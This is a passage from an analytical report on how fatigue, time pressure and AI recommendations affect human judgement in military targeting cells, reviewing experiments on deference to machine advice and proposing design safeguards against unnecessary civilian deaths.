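Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Their 135 volunteers played the part of drone operators. In each of 12 trials they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, the volunteers answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but did not disclose that its responses were random.

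When the robot disagreed, the volunteers reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their initial accuracy was 72.1%, but their final accuracy in trials where the robot disagreed was 53.8%. If their errors were evenly split between civilians and enemies, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.2, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy across all trials fell by only about half as much, to roughly 63%.

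In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed 67.3% of their identifications when a robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. People still changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that had no human features and displayed its answers in a text box. A military program without a face or voice could therefore influence people about as much.

In both experiments, people were more likely to change their answer if they had first said "enemy" than if they had first said "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. An officer who has just lost soldiers to rocket fire might instead be more likely to change an answer of "civilian".

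### Why the results differ

The gap between 3.9% and 58.3% is partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the machine disagreed. If the other rates are calculated the same way, using the rough estimate above, they are about 10% for cadets and 35% for the young public, compared with 58% for the robot's partners.

The evidence participants had probably explains much of the rest. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, but the drone volunteers had only their memory of a symbol that had disappeared. The volunteers' confidence in their first answers averaged 55 out of 100, with an average of 49 among those who later gave in to the robot and 66 among those who held out. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that it was guessing. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their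 own at 2.9. The cadets, by contrast, were slightly more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than people.

Expertise may also help, but experts still make many errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with online volunteers on teaching decisions. When the AI gave only a label and that label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the volunteers 76%. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly.

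Which experiment is more relevant to a targeting cell depends on the evidence in the file. Judging a clear image of a truck resembles the aircraft task, because the analyst can look for a launcher. Judging a name that software has picked out of thousands of phone records is more like the task with the vanished symbol, since an officer may have no practical way to check it. In such a case, even people who resist bad advice about images are likely to defer heavily to the software.

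Telling staff to be sceptical would not be enough, because they might also reject good recommendations. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task, and from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task. In the art task, the people who coped best with misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, which suggests that some were ignoring it. Training a targeting cell's staff with only faulty recommendations could produce the same habit, and they might later dismiss a correct warning about a school.

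### Advice about whose lives to risk

Software could also advise on moral questions, where no record of correct answers exists. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an assistant in a command-and-control simulation. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards the cadets faced a written dilemma with five options. These ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living, with six million deaths in total, to all the civilians dying and all the soldiers living, with four million deaths.

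After the cadets chose, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing every civilian. Thirty of them (48%) changed their answer, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of all cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so.

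Some cadets with a robot adviser wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot-advised group changed their views as often as the group with a human adviser. Very few in either group said they were just following the adviser. Most gave moral reasons, such as the lower death toll or the duty of soldiers to accept risk. A supervisor who read those explanations might think the cadets had reached their views independently.

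The study had no group that answered three times without advice, and nobody received the two recommendations in the reverse order. Some of the change in the cadets' answers could therefore come from being asked again, and the return towards protecting civilians could reflect their own values as much as the second recommendation. But the experiment suggests that the aim an adviser emphasises can affect a proportionality judgement. In the warehouse case, software that reported only the number of lives saved by destroying the launchers might lead an officer to accept more deaths among the neighbours.

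### Less time to decide

The aircraft results do not isolate the effect of time pressure, and the drone volunteers had no time limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) provides more direct evidence from medicine. It found that pathologists gave AI advice more weight under time pressure, and that those with more clinical experience relied on it less. Higher confidence during AI-assisted decisions was associated with greater reliance, so a pathologist who felt sure might have been repeating the AI's advice.

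It can be reasonable for an analyst to rely more on a machine when hurried. If the invented cell's software is right 90% of the time and a rested analyst is right 84% of the time, the software is right in 63% of their disagreements. If haste lowers the analyst's accuracy to 70%, that share rises to 79%, and deferring to the software seems more reasonable.

But this average does not show what happens in the cases that matter most. Among 1,000 people, the software would label 90 as combatants whom the hurried analysts would call civilians, and 63 of those 90 would actually be civilians. A hurried analyst therefore has good reason to trust the software more when it recommends holding fire, but much weaker reason when it recommends a strike. An experiment that reported only the average weight people gave to advice could not show whether they made this distinction.

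### Reliance after a night without sleep

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether tired people rely more on machines, although this is a common assumption. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for example, lists fatigue among the conditions that make automation complacency worse.

The study closest to military work is a US Navy one, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025). It analysed results from 36 service members who had trained to find threats on the sea floor and stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They searched sonar images at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the four sessions, software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled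 some harmless objects, and its error rates stayed the same throughout.

| Sessions with cueing | Alert (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy (0.5 = no better than chance, 1 = perfectly) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
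| Trust in the cueing (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

By the last session, the participants' average SAFTE alertness score had fallen to 58, well below the level of 70 that marks serious fatigue. They still found as many targets as before, but they were more confident in their false alarms, rating them 2.46 out of 5, compared with 2.11 when alert. In undersea work, commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object. A targeting cell that let confident judgements skip a second review would check fewer of its tired analysts' mistakes, because the analysts would be surer of them.

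The results do not show that the software protected participants from fatigue. In the only session without cueing, participants were alert and found 78.7% of the targets, almost the same as with cueing. In an earlier study by the same group, trained operators also maintained their performance through a sleepless night without cueing. Smith and colleagues therefore credit expertise and practice. Trust may also have fallen because participants had spent longer with an imperfect aid rather than because they were tired.

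Another experiment tested directly whether tired people follow a wrong recommendation. In Berlin, 32 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Each did one session during the day and one starting at 4 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it made its first mistake. Seven of the 16 students who had their second session by day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 who had it at night.

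The tired students compensated by checking more. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% during the day, and spent about three seconds longer before acting. But they reported more effort and became slower at a secondary task. Students with the more automated aid, which could also carry out repairs, had particular trouble at night when they had to work without it. The main result depends on one mistake by the aid and eight people who followed it, so the true effect could be much smaller. The students also knew the aid could fail, and an alarm drew their attention to every fault.

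In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used a similar simulation with 49 people, who came in at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. without staying up all night. The early group again monitored the system more, and took more steps to verify the aid's first wrong diagnosis. But the share of repairs that were correct did not differ significantly between the groups. It fell from 89% when the aid was correct to 17% when its diagnosis was wrong. On a separate test with several tasks at once, the early group noticed 64% of red warning lights and the late group 85%, a difference that appeared only when the main task was hard.

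A newer study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a different result. For each point that a person's fatigue rose above their own average, they were 1.40 times less likely to resolve a conflict that an automated system had missed. For each point that their workload rose above their average, they were 1.75 times less likely to do so.

These findings may be compatible. In the Berlin experiment, an alarm alerted the students, who could then make an effort to check the diagnosis. When automation misses something, there may be no alarm to prompt that effort. If this explanation is right, a tired analyst might examine a box labelled "launcher" with great care and still overlook the unmarked family beside it. No experiment has tested this with targeting staff, and the tasks differed in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

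### What a model of reliance must include

A single number for "trust in the machine" would be a poor basis for a model. In the Navy study, trust fell while people went on accepting and rejecting cues at about the same rates. In the study of missed conflicts, people resolved the conflicts better when they trusted the automation more than usual. A model should therefore use people's behaviour, rather than their trust ratings, to predict what they do with a recommendation.

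For a wrong recommendation to strike, the behaviour has at least three parts. Let k be the chance that an officer checks the evidence, v the chance that a check exposes the error, and f the chance that the officer follows the software anyway when the check settles nothing. If an officer who does not check always approves, then

P(wrong approval) = (1 − k) + k(1 − v)f

The values in this table are invented.

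| Officer's condition | Checks (k) | Check exposes error (v) | Defers if unsure (f) | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, with enough time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 15% |
| Rested, but hurried | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 53% |
| Tired, but careful | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 32% |

The tired officer checks more often than the rested one but still approves twice as many bad strikes, because the checks are less effective. A supervisor who monitored only whether officers opened the supporting evidence would rate the tired officer the safest of the three. The experiment by Clegg and colleagues illustrates that extra checking does not always lead to correct answers.

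The three values depend on more than the officer's condition. Workload and a long run of correct recommendations can lower k. Poor images or sources nobody can consult lower v. f may rise when superiors expect a strike or when officers fear blame for overruling the software. It should also differ between recommendations to strike and to hold fire, since deference has opposite effects on civilians.

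Errors of omission need a separate calculation, because there is no recommendation to check. The model would have to estimate how often the software fails to mark a civilian, and how often an analyst who is watching a marked truck notices that person unprompted. It would also need the software's error rate for the specific place and kind of target. If the software was trained mostly on images of desert roads, a cell working in a town could keep trusting it as much as before, even though it is less accurate there.

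## Systems that monitor their operators and adapt

A tired analyst may keep checking the software's labels but catch fewer of its mistakes without noticing. An adaptive system changes its display, pace or division of work according to the operator's estimated state. In the warehouse case, the software might estimate at 4 a.m. that the sensor analyst is badly impaired, and hold back the truck file until a colleague has also checked it.

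### What the software can measure

Designers usually infer an operator's fatigue or stress from indirect signals, each of which can have other causes.

| Source | What it measures | What designers infer | What else could cause the same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep records | Movement and pulse at the finger or wrist, converted into hours of sleep | Alertness, through a model such as SAFTE | Lying still while awake |
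| Short reaction test | Slow, missed and premature responses | Ability to stay attentive | Noise, illness, an unfamiliar test, lack of effort |
| Eye movements | Blinks, eyelid opening, how long the eyes rest on one spot | Drowsiness or disengagement | Dry air, glare, a screen with little on it |
| Heart rate | Pulse and the variation between beats | Stress or mental effort | Stairs, coffee, age, physical fitness |
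| Patterns of work | Time per file, pauses, corrections, share of time spent busy | Workload, haste or fatigue | Easier files, a slow network, a talk with the legal adviser |

Lasting differences between people complicate the design of systems that monitor operators. *The Effects of Individual Characteristics of the Naval Personnel on Sleepiness* followed 18 crew members of a Finnish missile boat. Older and longer-serving sailors showed more sleepiness and stronger stress responses, and fitter sailors showed less of both. A single alarm threshold for the whole crew would therefore flag some people more often than others. Guzzetti and Matsangas, in *The Sleep Regularity Index*, recommend recording how regular sailors' sleep is as well as how long they sleep, because two watch schedules can allow similar amounts of sleep but differ in its regularity.

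### Accuracy outside the laboratory

A sleep-based estimate needs data from the previous night, which is often missing. In *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value*, Markwald, Roma and colleagues describe a US Navy project that gave sleep-tracking rings to 1,362 sailors on nine destroyers for deployments of five to eleven months. About 27% of the sailors supplied data for more than three-quarters of the available nights, but 34% supplied data for less than a quarter. The barrier sailors reported most often was concern about safety. Commanders received summaries every two weeks, which could help them revise a schedule but not decide who should stand watch on a given night.

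The largest field study of reaction tests comes from an American air-ambulance company. *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 95,493 three-minute tests that crew members took around their shifts. A crew member failed a test by making 12 or more errors, meaning premature taps or responses slower than 355 milliseconds. Crew members failed 2.1% of tests overall, compared with 4.5% after less than four hours of sleep and 1.5% after seven to nine hours.

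The test therefore responds to sleep loss, but people passed over 95% of the tests they took after less than four hours' sleep. More than a third of the failures at the start of a shift came from people who reported seven to nine hours of sleep. Practice mattered too, since people failed 10.6% of their first two tests, which the researchers left out of the analysis. The researchers did not compare scores with mistakes at work, and most of them worked for the company that supplies the test. Scullin and colleagues' findings also suggest that someone could pass and still be readier to shoot than usual.

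Eye-tracking is less developed. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. As the session went on, the volunteers blinked more often and for longer. After a long wait for something to do, their eyes moved less and rested longer on one spot. Telling these states apart could be useful, because a break might help a drowsy analyst while a bored one might need more to do. However, when the researchers used the eye data to predict whether a volunteer's next response would be fast or slow, their best accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained and tested a separate classifier on each volunteer, so the figure does not show how well the method would work on somebody new.

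Laboratory results for heart rate and similar signals look far better. *Emotion-Aware Cognitive Load Management in Human-AI Teaming for Defense Operations* (Margondai, Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracies of 85% to 95% for stress detectors that combine several sensors. But researchers often divide their recordings at random, so the same person's data can appear in both the training set and the test set. *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition* found this kind of split in 28% of the results it tabulated. A detector that has learned the patterns of particular people may be much less accurate on new people.

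Fatigue experiments tend to exhaust people with long, difficult tasks, and *Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments* warns that the results may not carry over to milder, everyday fatigue. Tuning a detector to each user does not always make it accurate. In *Automatic Cognitive Fatigue Detection Using Wearable fNIRS and Machine Learning*, which used light sensors to measure brain activity, personally tuned detectors were between 55% and 91% accurate, with an average of 71%.

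There seem to be no published figures for how accurately heart rate or patterns of work reveal fatigue in a job like targeting. Rabat, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2025), in *Fatigue and management of warfighter mental endurance*, concluded that nobody had yet strictly validated a technology for predicting mental fatigue. They suggest that any new device should have to match an experienced non-commissioned officer at recognising it. In one experiment they describe, military evaluators watched four videos of a person becoming mentally tired and put them in the right order 45% of the time, compared with 4% by chance.

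### What an alarm means

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if impairment is uncommon. Suppose a detector catches 80% of impaired operators and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If operators are impaired in 10% of checks, 1,000 checks include 100 impaired operators and 900 unimpaired ones. The detector produces 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47% of its alarms are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the rate of impairment.

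| Operators impaired | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Impaired among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |

Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to a targeting cell, but the share of impaired operators could be high in a force that sleeps badly. According to Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023), sailors in the US surface fleet averaged about five hours and 15 minutes of sleep a day. If half of a cell's operators were impaired, most alarms would be correct, but 1,000 checks would produce 450 alarms, and there would be too few rested people to take over. Nearly one in five of the operators who triggered no alarm would also be impaired.

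A second test can reduce false alarms. If the cell acts only when both tests flag the operator, and the tests' errors are unrelated, the 10% case produces 64 correct alarms and nine false ones. About 88% of alarms are then correct, but the cell misses 36 impaired operators instead of 20. The gain is smaller if the same problem, such as a noisy room, affects both tests.

### Responding to an alarm

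The simplest response is to warn the operator privately. The air-ambulance crews saw their scores at once and could take themselves off duty without penalty. But people may ignore such a warning. *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions* found that severe sleepiness was common among merchant navy officers, but very few had ever withdrawn from a shift because of it. An analyst who knows that the cell is two people short will probably stay on duty too.

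Supervisors can change things that operators cannot, such as the roster. Destroyer captains in the study by Markwald and colleagues used the group reports to introduce quiet hours, add rest periods and check whether new watch schedules had improved sleep. One cleared the ship's internal schedule for two days before and after dangerous transits. These changes did not depend on knowing which sailors were tired, so errors in a few individuals' data would do little harm.

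Slowing the queue gives an impaired analyst more time for each file, but it may keep that analyst at the screen for longer. Requiring a second person adds a check but takes more labour. In the 10% example, a second person would have to review 170 of every 1,000 checks, and might have been awake all night too. Passing work to the machine needs no extra staff, which will make it tempting for a small cell, but it can remove the person who would have caught the machine's mistake.

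### Adjusting the pace of work

Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, designed a system that adjusts how long an operator spends on each decision. A drone visits several areas, and the operator examines the evidence from each and decides whether anything unusual is there. The model treats the decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. For an operator with no prior leaning, the chance of a correct answer after time t is

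P(correct) = Φ(μ√t/σ)

Here μ is how fast evidence builds up, σ is the noise, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. With the paper's figures of μ = 0.3 and σ = 1, the operator is right 83% of the time after 10 time units and 97% after 40. The designers use SAFTE to lower μ as the operator tires. If μ fell to 0.2, accuracy after 10 units would drop to 74%, and the operator would need 22.5 units to reach 83%.

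The software weighs the value of a more accurate answer against the delay to other tasks, and suggests how long to spend on each task. It also tracks how busy the operator has recently been. When that figure passes 85%, the software prescribes a rest of about 19 time units, long enough to bring the figure down to 70%. It combines the operator's answers about each area in a running sum, so one mistaken answer need not trigger a detection.

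The designers tested the design in a simulation of four areas, with no real operator. They assumed that people would follow the suggested times, and proposed hiding test tasks in the queue so that the software could update its estimate of the operator. When the penalty for delay is high enough, the best policy in the model gives some tasks no time. In a targeting cell, this would be safe only if an unreviewed file could not lead to a strike.

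### Fatigue-aware learning to defer

Srivastava and colleagues' system leaves the operator to judge each piece of evidence. Learning to defer is a different approach, in which software learns which cases to answer itself and which to hand to a person. Earlier methods assumed that the person was equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead let the person's accuracy, w, depend on n, the number of cases the person has already handled in a session. It rises during a warm-up:

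w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n/n_peak)²

After the peak, it falls along an S-shaped curve:

w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/[1 + e^(k(n − n_mid))]

The person starts at accuracy w₀, reaches w_peak after n_peak cases and then declines towards w_base. The decline is steepest at n_mid, and a larger k makes it more sudden. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. For a 200-case session, the formula gives a peak at 10 cases, then 98% accuracy after 50, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

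The designer also limits the share of cases that go to the person to a set range, such as 55% to 65%. During training, the software receives a point for every correct answer, whether the person or the AI gave it. It receives a penalty when the person's share is outside this range, and the penalty grows until the share returns to it.

The software assigns each new case to the person or the AI based on the image and the number of cases the person has already handled. Each case given to the person adds to that number, which changes their accuracy on every later case. The software learns by trial and error to save the person's most accurate period for cases that are hard for the AI. Late in a session, it may give even these cases to the AI.

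Zhang and colleagues compared the method with four others on pictures of everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and scenes that evoke emotions. They scored each method by its accuracy across every division of work, from all human to all AI. Their method beat the best of the others by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The next table gives results for the everyday objects under three patterns of fatigue. They did not retrain the software for any of these patterns.

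| Simulated person | Fatigue-aware method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate throughout | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Tires normally | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Tires rapidly | 71.7 | 67.5 |

A program simulated the tired people in these tests and generated their mistakes from the fatigue curve, so the results show that the method works if people tire in roughly that way. The only check against outside data used figures from 1997, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. The method still did best when the simulated person had the same decline, but no radiologist worked with the system.

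Zhang and colleagues did not build the method for targeting either, and several of its assumptions would be dangerous there. It counts only cases handled in the current session, so it would treat an analyst who starts at 4 a.m. after 21 hours awake as fresh. Tired people in the simulation choose wrong answers at random, which excludes any tendency for tired analysts to label more people as combatants. Every mistake also carries the same one-point penalty, so the software would give mistaking a civilian for a fighter the same weight as missing a fighter.

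### Military systems in use and in development

Armed forces already use software to plan around fatigue, including the US Air Force's FAST program and the Army's open-access tool for predicting alertness and timing caffeine (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022, *2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness*). Systems that monitor operators live are mostly still prototypes.

The US Navy's Command Readiness, Endurance and Watchstanding programme, CREW, is among the most advanced of these systems. It began as a response to two collisions in 2017 that killed 17 sailors. Investigators cited fatigue in both. Sailors wear a ring or wristband, and hubs around the ship collect the data without an internet connection. In a 2023 exercise, only 30% of the 244 participants managed to synchronise their devices with the hubs on an average day, though Rabat and colleagues report substantial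 technical improvement the next year. By 2025 the developers had begun evaluating how accurately the system predicted fatigue at sea.

A Navy engineer said in Military Times' *Starlink, Oura rings to help monitor sailor fatigue underway* (2025) that the CREW fatigue-monitoring system was not a programme of record and had no office to fund it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, has followed the problem since its *Navy Readiness* (2021). According to its latest update, the Navy expects to have a plan by September 2027 for funding and introducing a fatigue system. The Navy showed CREW at the Pentagon in May 2026, and *NHRC Showcases CREW Fatigue Risk Monitoring System at Pentagon Lab Day* (Lamkin, 2026) reports that the next version will add smartwatches. *U.S. Fleet Forces Commander Visits Naval Health Research Center* (Marciano, 2026) mentions wearables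 that alert commanders to sailors at risk, but still describes CREW as a study.

French military pilots have worn a single-sensor brain monitor on long flights, but it detected only microsleeps, lapses into sleep that last a few seconds. An Air Force magazine article, Fosnot's *Human Factors, Fatigue, and the Future of Safety in AMC Operations*, describes AI tools that could warn supervisors about fatigue, but it names no system in service.

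Defence systems that adjust operators' work in response to stress are at an even earlier stage. Margondai and colleagues simulated 100 operators whose software cut their workload when it classified them as stressed. The operators were overloaded 26% of the time, compared with 33% without the adjustment. But the researchers had not validated the stress detector, and they had written the rules for how operators became calm or stressed so that the adjustment would help. None of these projects was designed for a targeting cell.

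### Hiding fatigue and misusing the data

An operator who wants to stay on duty can drink coffee before a reaction test, take off the ring or lend it to a friend who sleeps well, and an operator who wants to leave can respond slowly on purpose. Combining several signals makes cheating harder but requires collecting more private data. It may be better to remove the reason to cheat. The air-ambulance company tried to do this by letting people withdraw without penalty, which is easier for a company with spare crews than for a headquarters at war.

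Operators also have reason to worry about who sees the results. In the destroyer project, some captains wanted data that identified sailors by name. One sensibly wanted to replace a helmsman who had slept badly before a difficult manoeuvre. But a captain could also use the same data to punish someone for staying up late or mark them down at promotion. Markwald and colleagues recommend assurances that nobody will use the data punitively. As of 2025, the Navy had not settled whether it could require sailors to wear the devices.

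A commander with too few analysts might also misuse a good score, treating "alert" as permission to add four hours to a shift. One safeguard would be to let scores shorten a shift but never extend it, and to send data that identifies operators to a medical officer outside the chain of command. Deleting the records quickly would protect operators further, but investigators might need them after a mistaken strike.

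More data will not help if leaders already know about the problem and accept it. One officer told GAO's auditors that colleagues had become almost senseless while navigating because leaders disregarded sleep requirements, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue among sleep-deprived sailors* (2021).

### Handing decisions to the machine

A system that hands work to software when its operators are performing worst removes the human check just when the cell is least able to notice errors. Supporters can reply that a tired person is a poor check. In the invented cell, a bad night leads the analysts to misidentify 218 of 900 civilians as combatants, while software that is right 90% of the time misidentifies 90, so on those figures the software should take over.

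But the cell could also require the analysts and the software to agree before calling anyone a combatant. If their mistakes were unrelated, this would misidentify only about 22 civilians, but it would identify 76 of the 100 combatants, compared with 90 for the software alone. Even badly impaired analysts would prevent about three-quarters of the software's mistakes about civilians if they judged the images for themselves. Most of that benefit would disappear if they had started to copy the software's labels.

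An adaptive system could therefore automate sorting files or recommending that the force hold fire, but leave approvals to strike until someone rested is available. Part of the risk of waiting would fall on the force's own side, since the launcher in the warehouse might fire again before the morning shift arrived.

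## Design measures against unnecessary force

A force can also guard against its staff's errors without knowing who is tired or stressed, for example by changing what the screen shows or how many people must agree before a strike. No published trial seems to have tested such measures in a targeting cell, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, simulations and civilian volunteers.

### Judging before the software answers

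An analyst who first sees the software's label "launcher" will expect a launcher when looking at the truck in the video. The interface could show the video without the label, have the analyst record a judgement and a confidence rating, and only then reveal the label.

Some support comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 online volunteers chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Volunteers followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think before accepting it, for instance by making their own choice first, than when they saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so staff in a targeting cell might press for their removal.

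Recording an answer does not stop people from abandoning it. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, volunteers identified each target before the robot responded, but when it disagreed, they changed their answer 58% of the time. The recorded answer is useful mainly because the cell can act on it. If an analyst first wrote "civilian" and changed it to "combatant" after seeing the label, the software could send the file to a colleague. The first answers would also help measure drift.

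Recording an unaided judgement takes a minute or two per file, but an officer has none to record when software picks a name out of thousands of phone records. The officer can still write down what evidence would be enough before opening the file, such as two sources who do not know each other, and then check whether the file contains it.

### Evidence against the strike and alternatives to it

A file that software assembles to support a target nomination will mostly contain evidence for the nomination. A panel beside the file could list the strongest evidence against the nomination, the age of each image and anything unchecked. In the Uruzgan case, such a panel could have kept showing the ground commander the Florida analysts' word "children" while others changed it to "adolescents". The Navy's TADMUS programme built displays on a similar principle for ship crews, but even if they helped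 with air defence, that would not prove that such a panel would improve targeting.

Much of the panel, such as the date of an image and the number of separate informants, comes directly from the records and needs no judgement from the software. This limits the risk that software which has built a bad case will also write a weak rebuttal. The panel also has to be short, because hurried staff will click past a long one.

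The same screen could list alternatives to killing, such as waiting for the road to clear, warning the people below or sending a patrol. A planner would need to spend time keeping the list realistic, because staff will learn to ignore it if it keeps offering patrols that aren't available.

### Why "unknown" should not be left to mean "enemy"

People may treat missing evidence as a sign of guilt. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) tested this on 2,204 members of the public. In the first study, 464 Americans read about a pilot who has followed an Islamic State chemical-weapons maker to a farmhouse in Iraq. A second person is inside, and the pilot must either kill both or let both live. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the second person.

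The share of participants who said the pilot should fire was 77.9% when the bystander was another Islamic State soldier, 58.5% when they knew nothing about the bystander, and 24.2% when the bystander was an innocent farmer. Participants rated the unidentified bystander as more deserving of death than any of the civilians, including one who profited from the war.

In a repeat with 271 Americans in 2020, 18 of the 37 who read about the unidentified person would have fired, and five of those 18 gave as a reason that the person was probably a member of Islamic State. Another 93 Americans estimated the chance of membership at 58% on average. Those who would have fired put it at 71%, and those who would not put it at 46%. Those who chose to fire may have done so because they suspected the bystander, or they may have found reasons for suspicion after deciding. A version with two invented countries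 produced similar estimates, so loyalty to the American side does not seem to explain them.

The effect was weaker in Britain. Of the British participants who read about an unidentified bystander, 32.5% would have fired, not significantly more than among those who read about an innocent one. British participants also scored lower on "total war" attitudes, such as the belief that everything is fair game in war, which Danielson and colleagues suggest may explain the difference.

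None of the experiments tested targeting staff, who have training and legal advice, although some of the data suggested that people with military ties were more willing to fire on the unidentified person. The results also concern how people weigh harm to others nearby, because the bystander was not the target.

A small bias of this kind could distort a casualty estimate. Suppose a strike would kill ten unidentified people near a target. An officer who gives each a 58% chance of being a fighter will expect about four civilian deaths. If nine in ten people in the area are civilians, as in the invented cell, the better estimate is nine. People close to a known fighter may be more likely to be fighters, but that assumption also needs evidence.

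A display should therefore not show "unknown" alone. It could show "identity not established: count as civilian", which follows the treaty's rule for people whose status is in doubt. The Pentagon used to object that this rule might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. That objection is weaker here, because the label can change as soon as there is evidence and a commander may still strike if the expected harm is not excessive.

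Stating the probability might also help, but the evidence is mixed. In another study, 297 Americans read an exact probability that the bystander belonged to Islamic State, and they were more willing to fire as it rose. Yet 30.3% would have fired even when the stated probability was zero. None of these studies compared different labels for the same person, so the wording suggested here still has to be tested.

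### Making "do not strike" the default

Software can block approval of a strike whenever a required check is missing or out of date. For example, if nobody has looked at a target yard in the past half hour, the software stops the strike without anyone having to object. Under command by negation, the strike would go ahead unless someone objected. The block would help a junior analyst who has noticed a school across the road but does not want to contradict a colonel.

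At Kunduz, a lock that prevented firing until the crew had compared the building with the no-strike list might have saved the hospital. The best objection is that a lock nobody could override might get soldiers killed. The crew's communications at Kunduz had failed, and they believed that soldiers on the ground needed help. One answer is to let a named officer override the lock for an immediate threat, provided that someone can see the target, which nobody on the ground at Kunduz could.

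Staff under pressure may also tick boxes without checking anything. A field that requires the time of the last image is slightly harder to fake than a box marked "done", and a later reviewer can compare the entered time with the video log.

Designers should be careful about making approval harder work than refusal. In the calculation about organisational pressure, the analyst needed 91% certainty to approve when both answers took equal effort. If the extra effort of each approval counted half as much as missing a combatant, the analyst would need 95% certainty and would identify five of the 100 combatants instead of 11. If it counted as much as missing a combatant, the analyst would do best never to approve anyone.

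### A second reviewer

A second reviewer adds information if they judge the evidence independently. The table again uses the invented cell of 100 combatants and 900 civilians.

| Who has to say "combatant" | Combatants identified | Civilians misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 84 | 143 |
| One stricter analyst | 71 | 66 |
| Two analysts, the second copying the first half the time | 77 | 83 |
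| Two analysts judging separately | 71 | 23 |

Two analysts judging separately find as many combatants as one stricter analyst but misidentify about a third as many civilians. Much of that advantage disappears if the second analyst copies the first, so the software should hide the first verdict from the second analyst. These figures assume that the analysts' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic if both watch the same blurred video. In that case, a different sensor may help more than a second analyst.

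The evidence that double review can work comes from medicine. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. A 2008 review by Taylor and Potts found that double reading with a further step to settle disagreements detected slightly more cancers than single reading and led to slightly fewer women being recalled. These gains are much smaller than those in the table, which suggests that real readers often make the same mistakes.

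Adding a second reviewer takes another person's time, and each reviewer may be less careful because the other is also checking. Managers can detect this drop in care with hidden test cases if they score each reviewer separately.

### Limits on files and hours

Having two reviewers is of little use if each has only 30 seconds per file. A cap limits the number of nominations a cell may process, based on how long a proper review takes. If four reviewers each have ten working hours in a 12-hour shift, and every file needs two 15-minute reviews, they can handle 80 files. If the software nominates 200, the other 120 wait.

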